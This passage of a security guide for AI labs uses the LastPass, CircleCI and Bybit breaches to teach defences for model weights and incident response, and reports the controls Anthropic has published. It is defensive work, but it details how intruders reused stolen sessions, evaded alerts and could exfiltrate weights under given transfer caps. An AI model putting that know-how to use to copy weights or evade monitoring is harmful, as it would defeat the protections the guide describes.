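At LastPass, the decryption key for the backups was in four engineers' vaults all year, although engineers seldom restore a database. If LastPass had made the key available only for approved restores, the intruder who got into one of those vaults on 12 August 2022 could not have decrypted the stolen SSE-C key. At CircleCI, the engineer's account could create production tokens at any time. If CircleCI had granted that permission only on request, the intruder would have had to request it first.

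The intruder can request access in the engineer's name. Automatic approval delays the intruder by only a few seconds, so a request has to depend on something a stolen session can't supply, such as a colleague's approval. The intruder can also wait for the engineer to make a genuine request. The LastPass intruder was in the company's cloud storage on and off for more than ten weeks, and a routine backup test in that time could have exposed the key.

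Researchers load checkpoints too often to ask for permission each time, but they can ask before copying weights out of the cluster or changing who can read the storage.

### Shortening the life of credentials

A service can set each credential to expire. This works well against thieves who collect credentials in bulk and try them later. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the thief began testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after collecting them. Credentials that lasted an hour would have expired by then.

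Making credentials expire quickly gives little protection while an intruder can still get the new ones, for example by remaining on the computer. LastPass replaced its AWS access keys in August 2022, which had the same effect as letting the old ones expire. But the ICO dates the first copying of data to the day after LastPass finished, probably because the intruder could read the new key in the vault. The CircleCI malware could likewise have copied each new session cookie.

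Programs can sometimes avoid storing a secret at all. CircleCI now advises customers to use OpenID Connect (OIDC) tokens wherever they can. The build service signs a statement identifying the build's project, and the customer's cloud provider checks the signature and returns a credential that soon expires. A customer who had done this in December 2022 would have had no AWS key in CircleCI's database for the intruder to copy. But anyone who can alter the build, or get the service to sign a false statement, can still get a credential that works for a short time. The same risk applies to a training job that requests its own access to a checkpoint store.

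### Tying a session to one computer

A service can also make a session useless on any other computer. When the engineer logs in, the laptop creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in its security chip, which doesn't release it. The service records the public key and sends the laptop a random number every few minutes. The chip signs the number, and the session continues only if the signature is valid. A thief who has copied the session cookie can't sign the number and soon loses access.

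Tying cookies to the device they were issued to would have stopped the CircleCI intruder early, because the intruder used the stolen session from a remote location. It might also have kept the LastPass intruder out of the engineer's vault. That intruder got past MFA with a copied trusted-device cookie, which would have failed on any other machine if it had been tied to the engineer's home desktop.

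In both cases, though, the intruder already controlled the engineer's own machine. Malware there can act through the engineer's browser while the chip signs each random number as usual. This leaves more traces on the machine, but the intruder can still use the session.

A session tied to one computer can create a token that works on other computers. The CircleCI intruder could have generated a production token through the engineer's laptop and used it from anywhere. So whoever sets up the sessions should check which credentials a session can create and restrict them too.

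Access keys for programs are strings of text, and many can't be tied to a chip. The owner can instead accept them only from certain network addresses, as CircleCI suggests for connections from its own service. The LastPass intruder fetched the backups from Amazon's cloud without entering the company's internal network. If the storage had accepted requests only from that network, the intruder would have needed access to it as well as the three stolen secrets.

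### Asking for a fresh proof or a second person

Step-up authentication requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action, even inside a logged-in session. An engineer who has been logged in since the morning might have to touch a hardware key before creating a production token. An intruder with only a stolen cookie can't do that, so this check would have kept the CircleCI intruder from creating the token needed to reach the databases.

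The LastPass app downloads the whole vault to the user's computer, and the master password decrypts all of it. Asking for more proof of identity before showing one entry would therefore not have stopped an attacker who already had the vault and the password. LastPass could instead have required the second factor at every vault login, with no exemption for trusted devices, or kept the backup keys outside the vault.

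Step-up authentication is weakest when the engineer can't see what they are approving. Malware can wait until the engineer is about to touch the hardware key for another reason, then slip in its own request. It's safer to show the request on a separate device, for example as "create a production token for 8 hours", and to make each approval valid for only one action.

Requiring two people to release a key makes it harder still to steal. If LastPass had required two of its four key holders to release the decryption key together, the intruder would have needed to compromise a second engineer's computer or exploit their mistake. The company could still have released the key with two of the four on holiday or ill.

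Approval by a second person helps only if that person reads the request, and people stop reading when there are too many. If forty researchers each loaded five checkpoints a day and every load needed approval, the approvers would get 200 requests a day and would soon click yes without looking. If only copying weights out of the cluster needed approval, there might be five requests a week, and those would probably get proper attention.

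### Keeping keys inside a service

A key-management service uses encryption keys on request without releasing them. Large files can't be sent to it, so a program usually encrypts each file with a separate key and has the service decrypt only that key.

If CircleCI's main key had stayed inside such a service, the intruder could have decrypted only what they asked the service to decrypt while they were still in CircleCI's systems, and any files whose own keys they had copied from memory.

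A key service might have helped LastPass, depending on who could use it. Its automatic backup system needed an SSE-C key to write files, and the same key also decrypted them. A key service can let the backup system encrypt files without letting it decrypt them. The source code would then not have contained an SSE-C key for the intruder to take.

If the engineer's AWS access key had been allowed both to fetch the backups and to have AWS decrypt them, the intruder would have needed one secret instead of three. The permission to decrypt should therefore belong to a separate account that nobody uses for everyday work.

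Model weights can sit behind a service in a similar way. A company that lets people use a model over the internet sends them the model's answers and keeps the weights. An API key, which lets a program query the model, is therefore much less valuable to a thief than a login to the checkpoint store, but it can still be misused. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key. The access stayed open for several weeks in 2026, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors could use the models outside their assigned work, but the article does not describe any theft of weights.

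### Limiting the data that leaves

If the other controls fail, the thief still has to get the data out. A gateway at the edge of the cluster can block connections to destinations that aren't on an approved list and cap the transfer speed of those it allows. Model weights are so large that a speed cap can greatly lengthen the time needed to steal them.

The time to copy a file, in seconds, is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2 hours 13 minutes) at 1 gigabit per second, or 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) at 10 gigabits per second.

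A thief can copy data for as long as a stolen credential works. The table shows the most they could copy at full speed before the credential expires.

| Credential lifetime | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.11 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 1 hour | 0.45 terabytes | 4.5 terabytes |
| 4 hours | 1.8 terabytes | 18 terabytes |
| 12 hours | 5.4 terabytes | 54 terabytes |

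Mara, the fictional researcher, has a cluster certificate that lasts 12 hours, so a thief who copies it has 6 hours on average to use it. In that time the thief could download 2.7 terabytes over the slower connection, more than the 2 terabytes of a model with a trillion parameters. To prevent the theft of even one terabyte by shortening certificate lifetimes alone, the laboratory would have to cut them to less than 2 hours 13 minutes on the slower connection and less than 13 minutes on the faster one.

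A short credential lifetime would not be enough to protect model weights. A thief who can renew the credential can resume copying where it stopped, and some storage services check a credential only when a download begins, so a large file may finish downloading after the credential expires. A short lifetime helps mainly by forcing the thief to keep coming back for a new credential.

A cap on transfer speed works no matter which credential the thief has. The table compares one terabyte of weights with a 16-gigabyte model of eight billion parameters.

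| Cap on outgoing data | 16 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 21 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 3.6 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 36 hours | 93 days |

The right cap on transfer speed depends on how long a thief might go unnoticed. CircleCI received a customer's alert seven days after the intruder copied its data. To keep a terabyte from leaving in that time, the cap would have to be below about 13 megabits per second. The LastPass intruder copied data over 34 days, by the ICO's dates, which would require a cap below 3 megabits per second.

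Researchers could probably work with a limit of 10 megabits per second for charts and logs. A 100-gigabyte dataset would take most of a day to transfer, so somebody would have to approve exceptions, and a thief might try to get one.

The cap has to cover the whole group. If forty researchers each have a separate cap of 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls a shared login machine could use all forty and copy a terabyte in under six hours. The intruder can also shrink the weights before copying them. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse.

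Data copied from one cloud account to another may never pass through the laboratory's gateway, so the rules on the storage itself have to block the copying.

Caps on data transfer do almost nothing to protect small secrets. A million 40-character keys total 40 megabytes and would take about half a minute to copy from CircleCI's systems, even at 10 megabits per second. Small models are nearly as exposed, as the first column of figures shows, so the laboratory has to protect them by controlling who can read the files.

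### What CircleCI said it would change

By the time CircleCI published its incident report in January 2023, it had restricted production access to a very small number of employees and added step-up authentication for them. It said this would help prevent unauthorised access to production "even in the case of a stolen 2FA-backed SSO session". Of the changes it announced, this one most directly addresses the attack, because the stolen session had been enough to reach production.

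CircleCI had also set its software to detect and block this malware's behaviour, and had added monitoring and alerts for the patterns it had seen in the attack.

CircleCI also planned to reduce session trust. It did not explain the phrase, which presumably means accepting a login for less time or for fewer actions. It planned to add authentication factors, replace access credentials more regularly and make its system permissions "more ephemeral", so that a stolen token would be much less useful to an attacker.

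CircleCI also planned to replace customers' GitHub tokens regularly and automatically, and to move to a different kind of GitHub connection whose tokens can have narrower permissions. A stolen token might then give access to one project's code instead of everything the customer had connected.

These changes address the attack well and would have forced the intruder to do more on the laptop itself. But malware there could still have waited for the engineer to complete a step-up login, and blocking one known piece of malware does little against an intruder who uses another.

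### The theft through Safe{Wallet}

A theft two years later shows how some of these controls perform in practice. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit through Safe{Wallet}, a service that lets several people jointly approve cryptocurrency transfers. Bybit used it to move money out of its offline wallet. US investigators blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that a Microsoft analyst also linked to the CircleCI breach.

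The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the Safe{Wallet} team's preliminary findings a week later. The team said the attackers had got in through a developer's compromised machine and that outside researchers had found no flaw in the source code, but did not mention session tokens. In a longer statement on 6 March, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe said the attackers had hijacked AWS session tokens to get past MFA, and that the developer was one of very few people with higher access.

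Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, by a company that sells security software, puts the published findings in order.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The developer runs a malicious program, and the intruders take over the developer's Mac |
| 5 February | They enter Safe's AWS account with the developer's session tokens |
| 5 to 17 February | They explore the account |
| 19 February | An archived copy of Safe's website contains their altered code |
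| 21 February | Bybit's staff approve the transfer, and the altered code disappears from the site |

Safe's AWS account made people repeat MFA every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The intruders altered the website two weeks after they first got in, so they evidently kept getting fresh access, most likely by taking each new token from the infected Mac. They may also have set up a foothold inside AWS, since Elastic notes traffic from there to the attackers' servers on 17 February.

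One AWS check stopped the intruders from registering their own MFA device on the developer's account. Elastic explains that the stolen tokens lacked the proof of MFA that such a change requires. If the intruders had registered a device, they could have logged in without the developer's Mac. Instead they used the developer's sessions, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says they kept to the developer's normal working hours to avoid notice.

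Tying the session to the Mac would have hindered the attackers. According to The Hacker News, their requests came through a commercial VPN and were labelled as coming from Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. So they were using the tokens on another machine, where Safe could have rejected the tokens. The attackers could still have used their malware to work through the Mac.

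Several Bybit employees had to sign each transfer, but this check failed because they all relied on Safe's website, which displayed the correct destination while the altered code sent the money elsewhere. The attackers didn't need to steal anyone's signing key, because the keyholders signed the transfer themselves. In a laboratory, a second approver likewise adds no protection if both approvers read the same altered page, even on separate, clean computers.

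The Wilson Center suggests Bybit could have checked the raw transaction data instead of the page, simulated the transfer before signing it, or delayed large withdrawals. A laboratory could similarly delay large copies of weights by a few hours and have the second approver read the request from the storage system's own records.

CryptoSlate also lists a rule requiring several colleagues to review changes to production. If the rule was in force in February, the intruders bypassed it. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports Bybit's early finding that the attack came through the S3 storage that held Safe's web page. Elastic says it is unclear whether the attackers replaced a single file there or rebuilt the whole application. If they replaced a file, nobody would have had to approve it, because source code review doesn't cover direct writes to storage.

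A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped the attackers, who uploaded a small change and took no large amount of data. The same method would work against a laboratory whose researchers can overwrite a shared checkpoint or training script.

Safe's account was preliminary, and heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* notes that it had gaps because the attackers had deleted their malware and the developer's command history. Elastic adds that the developer's exact AWS permissions are not publicly known. It is therefore uncertain how much removing standing access would have helped. Safe had already restricted this access to a few developers, but the attackers compromised one of them.

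### What AI developers say they do

In May 2024 the research institute RAND published a report on securing AI model weights that defined five security levels. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest, SL5, is meant to stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. The levels gave AI developers a common way to describe which attackers they expected to keep out.

A year later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the controls that the company had introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Many correspond to those above:

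- **Access on request with a second person.** An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's approval at that moment. The permission then expires by itself.
- **Caps on outgoing data.** Anthropic called these preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights before anyone noticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already got deep into its systems.
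- **Limits on sessions.** The report lists session timeouts, hardware keys for MFA and access rules that take the context of a login into account.
- **Approved programs only.** Employees' computers block software that isn't on a list.

Anthropic gives no session length or speed for the cap, so outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic for its models. It may have good reason, since it says it leaves parts of its later security plans unpublished to avoid helping attackers.

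Anthropic said the cap was more specific to protecting model weights than its other controls, and that introducing it had forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. A small lab might learn the same about its own systems just by measuring outbound data, before it blocks anything.

Anthropic designed the scheme to protect against criminals, corporate spies, terrorist groups and ordinary employees, but not against state programmes that target the company specifically, or employees who already have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An attack like the one on Safe{Wallet}, in which a state-backed group targeted one developer, would therefore be out of scope, though the controls might still stop it. In the report, Anthropic also acknowledged exceptions and bypasses that it was working to reduce.

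Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, including in its main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Blockchain News reports that when Anthropic made this change in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not currently possible.

Anthropic's plans for stronger isolation have changed. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted whether isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main research work under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much they slowed people down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical security. It aimed to finish a broad tightening of its internal systems by July 2027, but said it could not promise any specific level of protection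 against future attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company says the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

### Which claims outsiders have checked

Most of this is Anthropic's own description. Outsiders have examined some of it, but not always the parts that would matter most to a thief.

| What Anthropic describes | Outside check |
|---|---|
| General management of security | Auditors, for certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 |
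| Early design of the May 2025 controls | Outside auditors, who suggested important improvements |
| Resistance to simulated attacks | Penetration testers hired by Anthropic, whose results the 2025 report does not give |
| Two-person approval for weights, as it works each day | None described |
| Caps on outgoing data | None described |

An ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor found a working system for managing security risks, but a company can earn one without anyone trying to copy a checkpoint with an employee's stolen session. The audits of the early design come closer to testing this, though a good design can still have exceptions that let people bypass it, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own design had some.

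Anthropic's safety policy now provides for outside review of its published Risk Reports, and the company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request a review. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time.

Some of the protection also depends on other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a blog post, argues that weights can be no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. It considered Anthropic unlikely to withstand corporate spies inside those companies, and therefore probably in breach of its own commitment. This is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic's deputy security chief responded to it with a note. Anthropic had said in 2025 that its partners must have equivalent controls, including approval by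 more than one person. A laboratory that rents its cluster should ask the provider which of its staff can read the disks.

A lab can test its limits more directly by making a file of random numbers as large as a real checkpoint, putting it in the same store and asking a colleague with ordinary researcher access to copy it to an outside computer. If the copy finishes, a thief would need the same amount of time to steal the real checkpoint.

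## Detecting an intrusion and replacing the exposed credentials

LastPass and CircleCI both kept logs while the intruders copied their data, but neither company noticed until the copying had stopped, so the logs could only help establish what had happened. LastPass's security team learned of the intruder's activity in cloud storage on 2 November 2022, 41 days after the last known copying. A customer alerted CircleCI on 29 December, a week after the theft.

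### Why valid credentials raise few alarms

A monitoring service compares an account's activity with its permissions and its usual behavior. If a thief logs in as an engineer and reads files the engineer is allowed to read, the service will find very little to report.

According to Computer Weekly, LastPass said that logging and alerting had been on throughout but had not immediately shown anything odd. The intruder was using an engineer's valid credentials in storage that other staff also used, so investigators at first struggled to tell the intruder's activity from theirs. According to the statement quoted in IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer’s home computer hacked*, GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, eventually detected the intrusion. It raised an alert when the intruder tried to use cloud roles (sets of permissions that an account can take on temporarily) for something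 the account was not authorised to do.

That alert came on 15 October, which was 57 days after the first copying going by the ICO's dates, or 37 days going by LastPass's own dates for the customer database.

GuardDuty had also detected the intruder on the developer's laptop in August, when the intruder used the developer's account to try commands it had no permission to run. In both cases, the intruder was detected after trying something the stolen account was not allowed to do. Narrow permissions therefore help detect intruders as well as limit damage, because an intruder is refused sooner. The CircleCI engineer could create production tokens as part of the job, so an intruder doing the same would not have been refused.

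CircleCI wrote that its authentication, security and tracing tools let it diagnose the intrusion comprehensively afterwards. It did not mention any alarm from those tools between the intruder's first known activity on 19 December and the customer's warning ten days later. The customer had noticed suspicious use of the token that connected its GitHub account to CircleCI. Misuse may have been easier for the customer to spot, because a customer can learn what a build service normally does with its code, while CircleCI's engineers work in production in many different ways.

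### The alert that went to the wrong people

LastPass's security operations centre, which reviews alerts first, handled the August and October alerts very differently. In August it could not confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it asked for help through three mailing lists. A formal investigation began the next day, and Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, joined the day after that.

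In October the centre again could not confirm the activity, and it followed its standard procedure and wrote to a mailing list for the company's AWS systems. LastPass had separated its operations from its sister company GoTo at the end of 2021, but almost ten months later only one person on the list, a director of software development engineering, worked for LastPass. The others were on GoTo's AWS team. The director and the GoTo team misunderstood each other about who should investigate, and a second alert on 22 October did not clear up the confusion. The wider security team heard nothing until 2 November, 18 days after the first alert.

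A quicker response would not have prevented the theft of the backups, because the copying had ended 23 days before the first alert. But the intruder was still active in LastPass's storage after the alert, and the last activity the company saw was on 26 October, 11 days later.

LastPass probably also warned customers later because of the delay. It told them on 22 December, 50 days after its security team heard about the alerts, that the intruder had copied their vaults. If an investigation of the same length had started on 15 October, LastPass would have told them on 4 December. The extra 18 days would have given customers with weak master passwords more time to change the passwords in their vaults before a thief could use them.

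The list failed because it was out of date after a reorganisation, and as far as the published account shows, nobody had tested it. LastPass later added its wider security team to the list.

### Signals that would have come earlier

Several of the intruders' actions were unusual enough to notice before or during the copying. The dates below are the earliest on which each signal could have appeared.

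| Signal | LastPass | CircleCI | In a research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login or session from a network the person has never used | 12 August, a week before the first copying | 19 December, three days before the copying | Useful, though people travel and use VPNs |
| Someone exports a vault or creates a long-lasting credential | 20 August | Between 16 and 22 December, if the intruder created a token | Useful, because researchers seldom do either |
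| Large reads of stored data | 19 August | 22 December | Weak inside the cluster, strong at its edge |
| Commands that explore an account | Unknown | 19 December | Weak, because researchers do this every day |

Checking for unfamiliar networks is a less reliable way to detect an intruder than the dates suggest, because an intruder can choose a VPN exit in the engineer's city or send commands through the engineer's computer. A check for staff sessions coming from data centres and VPN providers might have detected the intruder at CircleCI, who used both.

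Reading a backup was a better sign of an intrusion at LastPass than it would be in most places, because an automatic system writes backups constantly but people read them only for a restore or a test. If LastPass had compared each large read with a list of planned restores, the copying would have stood out on its first day, a month before it ended.

The forty researchers in the earlier example, by contrast, load about 50,000 checkpoints a year. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of those loads would produce 500 false alarms a year to catch a theft that may happen once in several years. People would soon turn it off or ignore its alerts.

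The same group copies weights out of the cluster only about 260 times a year, and each copy should have an approved request. A program can check each copy against the requests and raise an alarm only for copies without one, so the laboratory can investigate every alarm.

Advice written for other systems needs the same adjustment. Karmi and colleagues told CircleCI's customers to look for commands that list storage or identify a key's account, for refused requests, and for connections made by tools such as curl or boto3, Amazon's library for Python. These are good signs of an intruder on a build service, which has a narrow job, but on a research team many scripts use boto3, and a newcomer may have a dozen requests refused in a morning. Karmi and colleagues also suggested looking for newly created users, SSH keys and tokens, which intruders create to get back in later. That suggestion carries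 over much better.

After the breach, LastPass deployed what the ICO calls deception technology, meaning decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. A laboratory could put a file of random numbers in its checkpoint store, name it after an unreleased model and raise an alarm when anyone reads it. It could also leave a cloud key that grants no access among the real ones on each laptop. Malware that collects every key it finds would take the decoy too, and an alarm would go off when the thief tried to use it. An alarm from a decoy is almost never caused by a researcher doing ordinary work. Backup and indexing programs will read the decoy file, so the laboratory has to exempt them, and an intruder who takes over an exempt program can then read the file unnoticed. A careful thief may also recognise a decoy.

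Missing data can also be a sign of an intrusion. Intruders can tamper with a detection agent, as one did at LastPass, so a laptop that still connects to the cluster after its agent stops reporting warrants a phone call. A storage log that is suddenly empty also warrants one.

### Testing whether an alert reaches someone who can act

The LastPass mailing list would have failed a very simple test. A research group can run one like this:

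1. Choose an action that should raise an alarm, such as reading the decoy checkpoint or trying to change who can read the store. Use a test account that looks like an ordinary researcher's, and give it no access to real weights.
2. Tell one senior person in advance, so that nobody calls the police, and nobody else.
3. Carry out the action and write down the time.
4. Write down when the alert appears, when a person first reads it, and when someone disables the test account.
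5. Repeat the test at night, during a holiday, and after any reorganisation.

The test ends only when the account stops working. A reply that somebody is looking into the alert is not enough, because LastPass also had people looking into its October alert. Whoever receives the alert must be able to disable an account without first finding out who is responsible for the problem, and must know that they won't be punished for disabling one by mistake.

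The time needed to copy the weights is a rough upper limit on how long the response can take. A group that takes nine hours to disable the account at night would be too slow to stop a terabyte from being copied at 1 gigabit per second, but fast enough at 100 megabits per second. It could hire someone for the night shift or lower the cap on outgoing data, and the cap is likely to be much cheaper. A 16-gigabyte model can be copied in minutes at either speed, too quickly for anyone to respond, so the group has to block that copy in advance.

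A good test result can be misleading if the tester always triggers the same alert, because people learn to recognise it. The test also doesn't cover actions that raise no alert.

### Why new keys did not keep the LastPass intruder out

After the August alert, LastPass took the developer's laptop for examination, issued a new one and replaced the developer's login. It listed the credentials in the stolen code and replaced the unencrypted ones first. Between 16 and 18 August it also replaced the AWS access keys, although these had not been in the stolen code.

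LastPass replaced the access key promptly and correctly. But the engineers needed the new key, so LastPass stored it where the old one had been, in a vault that the intruder could already open. The copying began on 19 August, and the intruder exported the vault's contents the next day.

LastPass thought the stolen copy of the SSE-C key was still safely encrypted, so it replaced the key only during a six-week rebuild of its development environment. The ICO's notice does not date the replacement, but in the list of stolen backups, the last piece of the customer database that the intruder copied dates from 16 September, 36 days after the first alert. Amazon releases a file protected in this way only if the request includes the right key, so the stolen key apparently still worked on backups made that day.

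Replacing the SSE-C key early might have protected the backups far better than replacing the access keys did. All five stolen pieces of the database dated from 20 August or later, so if LastPass had encrypted its backups with a new SSE-C key from 19 August, the old key would not have decrypted any of them. LastPass would have stored the new key, encrypted, in a code repository, and the intruder no longer had access to the development environment. The intruder could still have succeeded if the vault held another way to get the new key, such as a login for the repository or a copy in a note, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

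The ICO accepted that the two attacks came only hours apart, which limited LastPass's chance to prevent the second. LastPass could not have known on 16 August that a keylogger was running on an engineer's home desktop. But it knew which vaults would hold the replacement keys, and it could have asked which computers opened those vaults.

Before issuing new secrets, responders should identify every machine that will receive them and isolate or replace it. A machine receives a secret if someone stores or types it there, or opens a vault containing it there. Any secret issued before the last of these machines is isolated or replaced counts as exposed, however new it is.

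A security team can isolate a machine without finding malware on it. LastPass could have given its four engineers clean company laptops, changed their master passwords on those laptops, cancelled every trusted-device cookie and refused vault logins from any other device. This would have shut out the intruder even if nobody had discovered the keylogger, provided the new laptops stayed clean.

The rule applies to issuing new secrets, not to cancelling old ones. Cancelling is safe immediately because a cancelled key is useless on any machine, but whatever relied on the key stops working until a new one arrives. LastPass could probably have gone without new backups for a day or two while it checked four people's computers. The choice was harder for CircleCI, whose customers needed the key every minute.

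### CircleCI's response, hour by hour

CircleCI published the time of nearly every step. The right-hand column counts from the moment it cut off the engineer whose laptop was infected.

| Time (UTC) | Step | Time since the engineer's access ended |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December, 04:00 | Begins replacing customers' GitHub tokens | 4½ days before |
| 4 January, 16:35 | Ends all of the engineer's access | 0 |
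| 4 January, 18:30 | Ends production access for nearly all employees | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 4 January, 22:30 | Has replaced every production machine that might have been exposed | 5 hours 55 minutes |
| 5 January, 02:30 | Warns customers | 9 hours 55 minutes |
| 5 January, 03:26 | Cancels all project API tokens, which programs use to control one project | 10 hours 51 minutes |
| 6 January, 05:00 | Cancels personal API tokens created before 5 January | 36 hours 25 minutes |
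| 6 January, 10:15 | Has replaced all tokens for Bitbucket, another site that stores code | 41 hours 40 minutes |
| 7 January, 07:30 | Finishes replacing GitHub tokens | 62 hours 55 minutes |
| 12 January, 00:00 | AWS has finished notifying customers whose keys may be affected | 7 days 7 hours |

CircleCI responded in a sensible order on 4 January. It first cut off the account it knew the intruder had used, then the accounts the intruder might have used. It had no evidence that any other employee's account was compromised, but proving each one safe would have taken longer than removing access. It then replaced the machines, once almost nobody could log in to the new ones and reinfect them.

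CircleCI warned customers four hours after the last machine was clean. An earlier warning would have given them more time, but anyone who responded by entering a new AWS key in CircleCI would have put it into systems that the intruder might still have been reading. CircleCI told customers that anything they entered after 5 January was secure. It could have asked them earlier to cancel their keys and wait to store new ones, but that would have stopped their builds, and on 31 December CircleCI still did not know whether more than one customer was affected.

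CircleCI cancelled every personal API token created before 00:00 on 5 January, including replacements that customers had made on 3 January. The cutoff was an hour and a half after the machines were clean, and it follows the rule from the LastPass case.

CircleCI's decision to start replacing GitHub tokens on 31 December is harder to judge. At that point it knew only about a stolen GitHub token, and leaving the old ones in use would have been worse. But for the next four and a half days, it was putting new tokens into production systems that the engineer's account could still access. This probably did no harm, since CircleCI has no record of the intruder in production after 22 December, but it could not have known that at the time. CircleCI does not say in its report whether it replaced those early tokens again after 4 January, which would have been prudent.

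Replacing the GitHub tokens took 7 days and 3½ hours, even though GitHub raised its limit on how many requests CircleCI could send. Replacing the Bitbucket tokens took 3 hours and 35 minutes. CircleCI did not say how many tokens it replaced for either site, so the difference may reflect how many customers used each one. A company that depends on an outside service to replace its credentials can go no faster than that service allows, so it should find out the limit in advance.

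A laboratory can estimate how long it would take to replace all its credentials. If forty researchers each have nine kinds of credential, there are 360 to replace. At ten minutes per credential, two administrators working in parallel would need 30 hours without a break. A script that replaces the three or four most powerful kinds would cut the urgent part to about an hour.

Six days passed between the customer's warning and the end of the engineer's access, much longer than any step took on 4 January. CircleCI needed that time to find out how the intruder had got in. It might have saved some of those days by removing most production access on 30 December, when it confirmed that the token was stolen, and investigating afterwards. It managed with an extremely small group of people in production from 4 January, so it could presumably have done so five days earlier. But few companies would shut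 out most of their engineers over one customer's token, and given the evidence available on 30 December, doing so might have looked like an overreaction.

### A procedure for a compromised research laptop

The procedure below applies the lessons of both cases to a researcher whose laptop is infected with malware. Two people should carry it out, one taking the steps and the other recording what happened and when.

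1. Isolate the laptop. Disconnect it from every network, leave it switched on so that investigators can examine its memory, and stop any scheduled updates. An upgrade at the wrong moment hampered the investigation of the LastPass developer's laptop. This step fails if someone only sends a remote command to a laptop whose management software the intruder has disabled. It also fails if the researcher discusses the problem by email or chat, which the intruder may be reading, so people should use the phone.

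2. End every session. Disable the researcher's SSO account, then log the researcher out of each connected service separately, because a service that has issued its own cookie may go on accepting it. Close open connections to the cluster too, since removing a login key does not disconnect someone who is already in. Cloud tokens that the researcher's login has already issued can work for another hour or more unless an administrator adds a rule refusing anything issued before a given time. Cancel tokens for the model hub and experiment tracker now, and replace them later.

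3. Find every credential created since the compromise. Search for access keys, SSH keys, tokens, users and registered login devices that the researcher's accounts have added, and then for anything those have added in turn. The usual mistake is to start too late. CircleCI told its customers to search from 16 December, the day malware infected the laptop, although it saw no activity in its systems until the 19th. If nobody knows when the infection happened, start from the last date on which there is good reason to believe the laptop was clean.

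4. Stop or inspect running jobs. A job can keep running for weeks after its owner has lost all access. Stop any job that the researcher doesn't recognise, after cutting its network connection and saving its code. For a long training run that began before the infection, compare its code with a trusted copy. It may still reload a script that the intruder has changed since, so the safest course is to let it save a checkpoint, stop it and restart it from inspected code. Teams will be tempted to skip this for an expensive run.

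5. Replace the secrets. List every machine that will receive the new ones, including colleagues' laptops, shared login machines and build machines, and make sure each is clean or isolated before issuing anything. Karmi and colleagues suggested a simple table of secrets, with one column to mark each as replaced and another for severity, so that the ones with the widest permissions get attention first. This step fails when people create the new key and forget to cancel the old one. CircleCI added a field that showed its customers when each stored secret had last changed, and a laboratory should check in some similar way, preferably by trying the old credential.

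6. Review the storage logs. Look for reads by the stolen account, by anything found in step 3 and by jobs from step 4, and compare the amount read with the amount that left the cluster. Save a copy of the logs in the first hour, because some services delete them after a week. If nobody had turned on logging for reads, the absence of entries means nothing, and the laboratory should assume that the thief copied every checkpoint the account could open.

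7. Notify outside services. Tell the cloud provider, code host, model hub and any partner whose data or keys were within reach, and ask for records that only they hold. Notification fails if it is vague, because the recipient needs the account name, the dates and the network addresses to search for. If personal data may be involved, UK law gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the ICO, unless a risk to people is unlikely. In LastPass's case the ICO counted from 27 November, when investigators concluded that the intruder might have taken personal data, and accepted its report of 30 November as being in time.

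Some of these steps can happen in parallel, but nobody should start step 5 for a machine that has not been through step 1, even if its owner urgently wants to get back to work.

### The first day

Suppose malware infects the laptop of Mara, the fictional researcher. Her laboratory has not yet closed her direct route to the checkpoint store, but its gateway limits data leaving the cluster to 10 megabits per second.

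| Tuesday | What the laboratory does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Mara reads a warning about a Python package and phones the security lead | She installed it on Monday at 15:20 |
| 09:15 | She turns off the Wi-Fi and leaves the laptop running | Its detection agent stopped reporting on Monday at 15:26 |
| 09:25 | The lead disables her SSO account and ends her sessions one service at a time | The notebook server still accepts her old cookie until someone restarts it |
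| 09:50 | An administrator saves the logs and cancels her model-hub, tracker and GitHub tokens | |
| 10:10 | They list what her accounts have created since 15:20 on Monday | A cloud access key from 17:12 and a cluster job from 17:40, neither of them hers |
| 10:15 | They disable the key and refuse all sessions made with it | |
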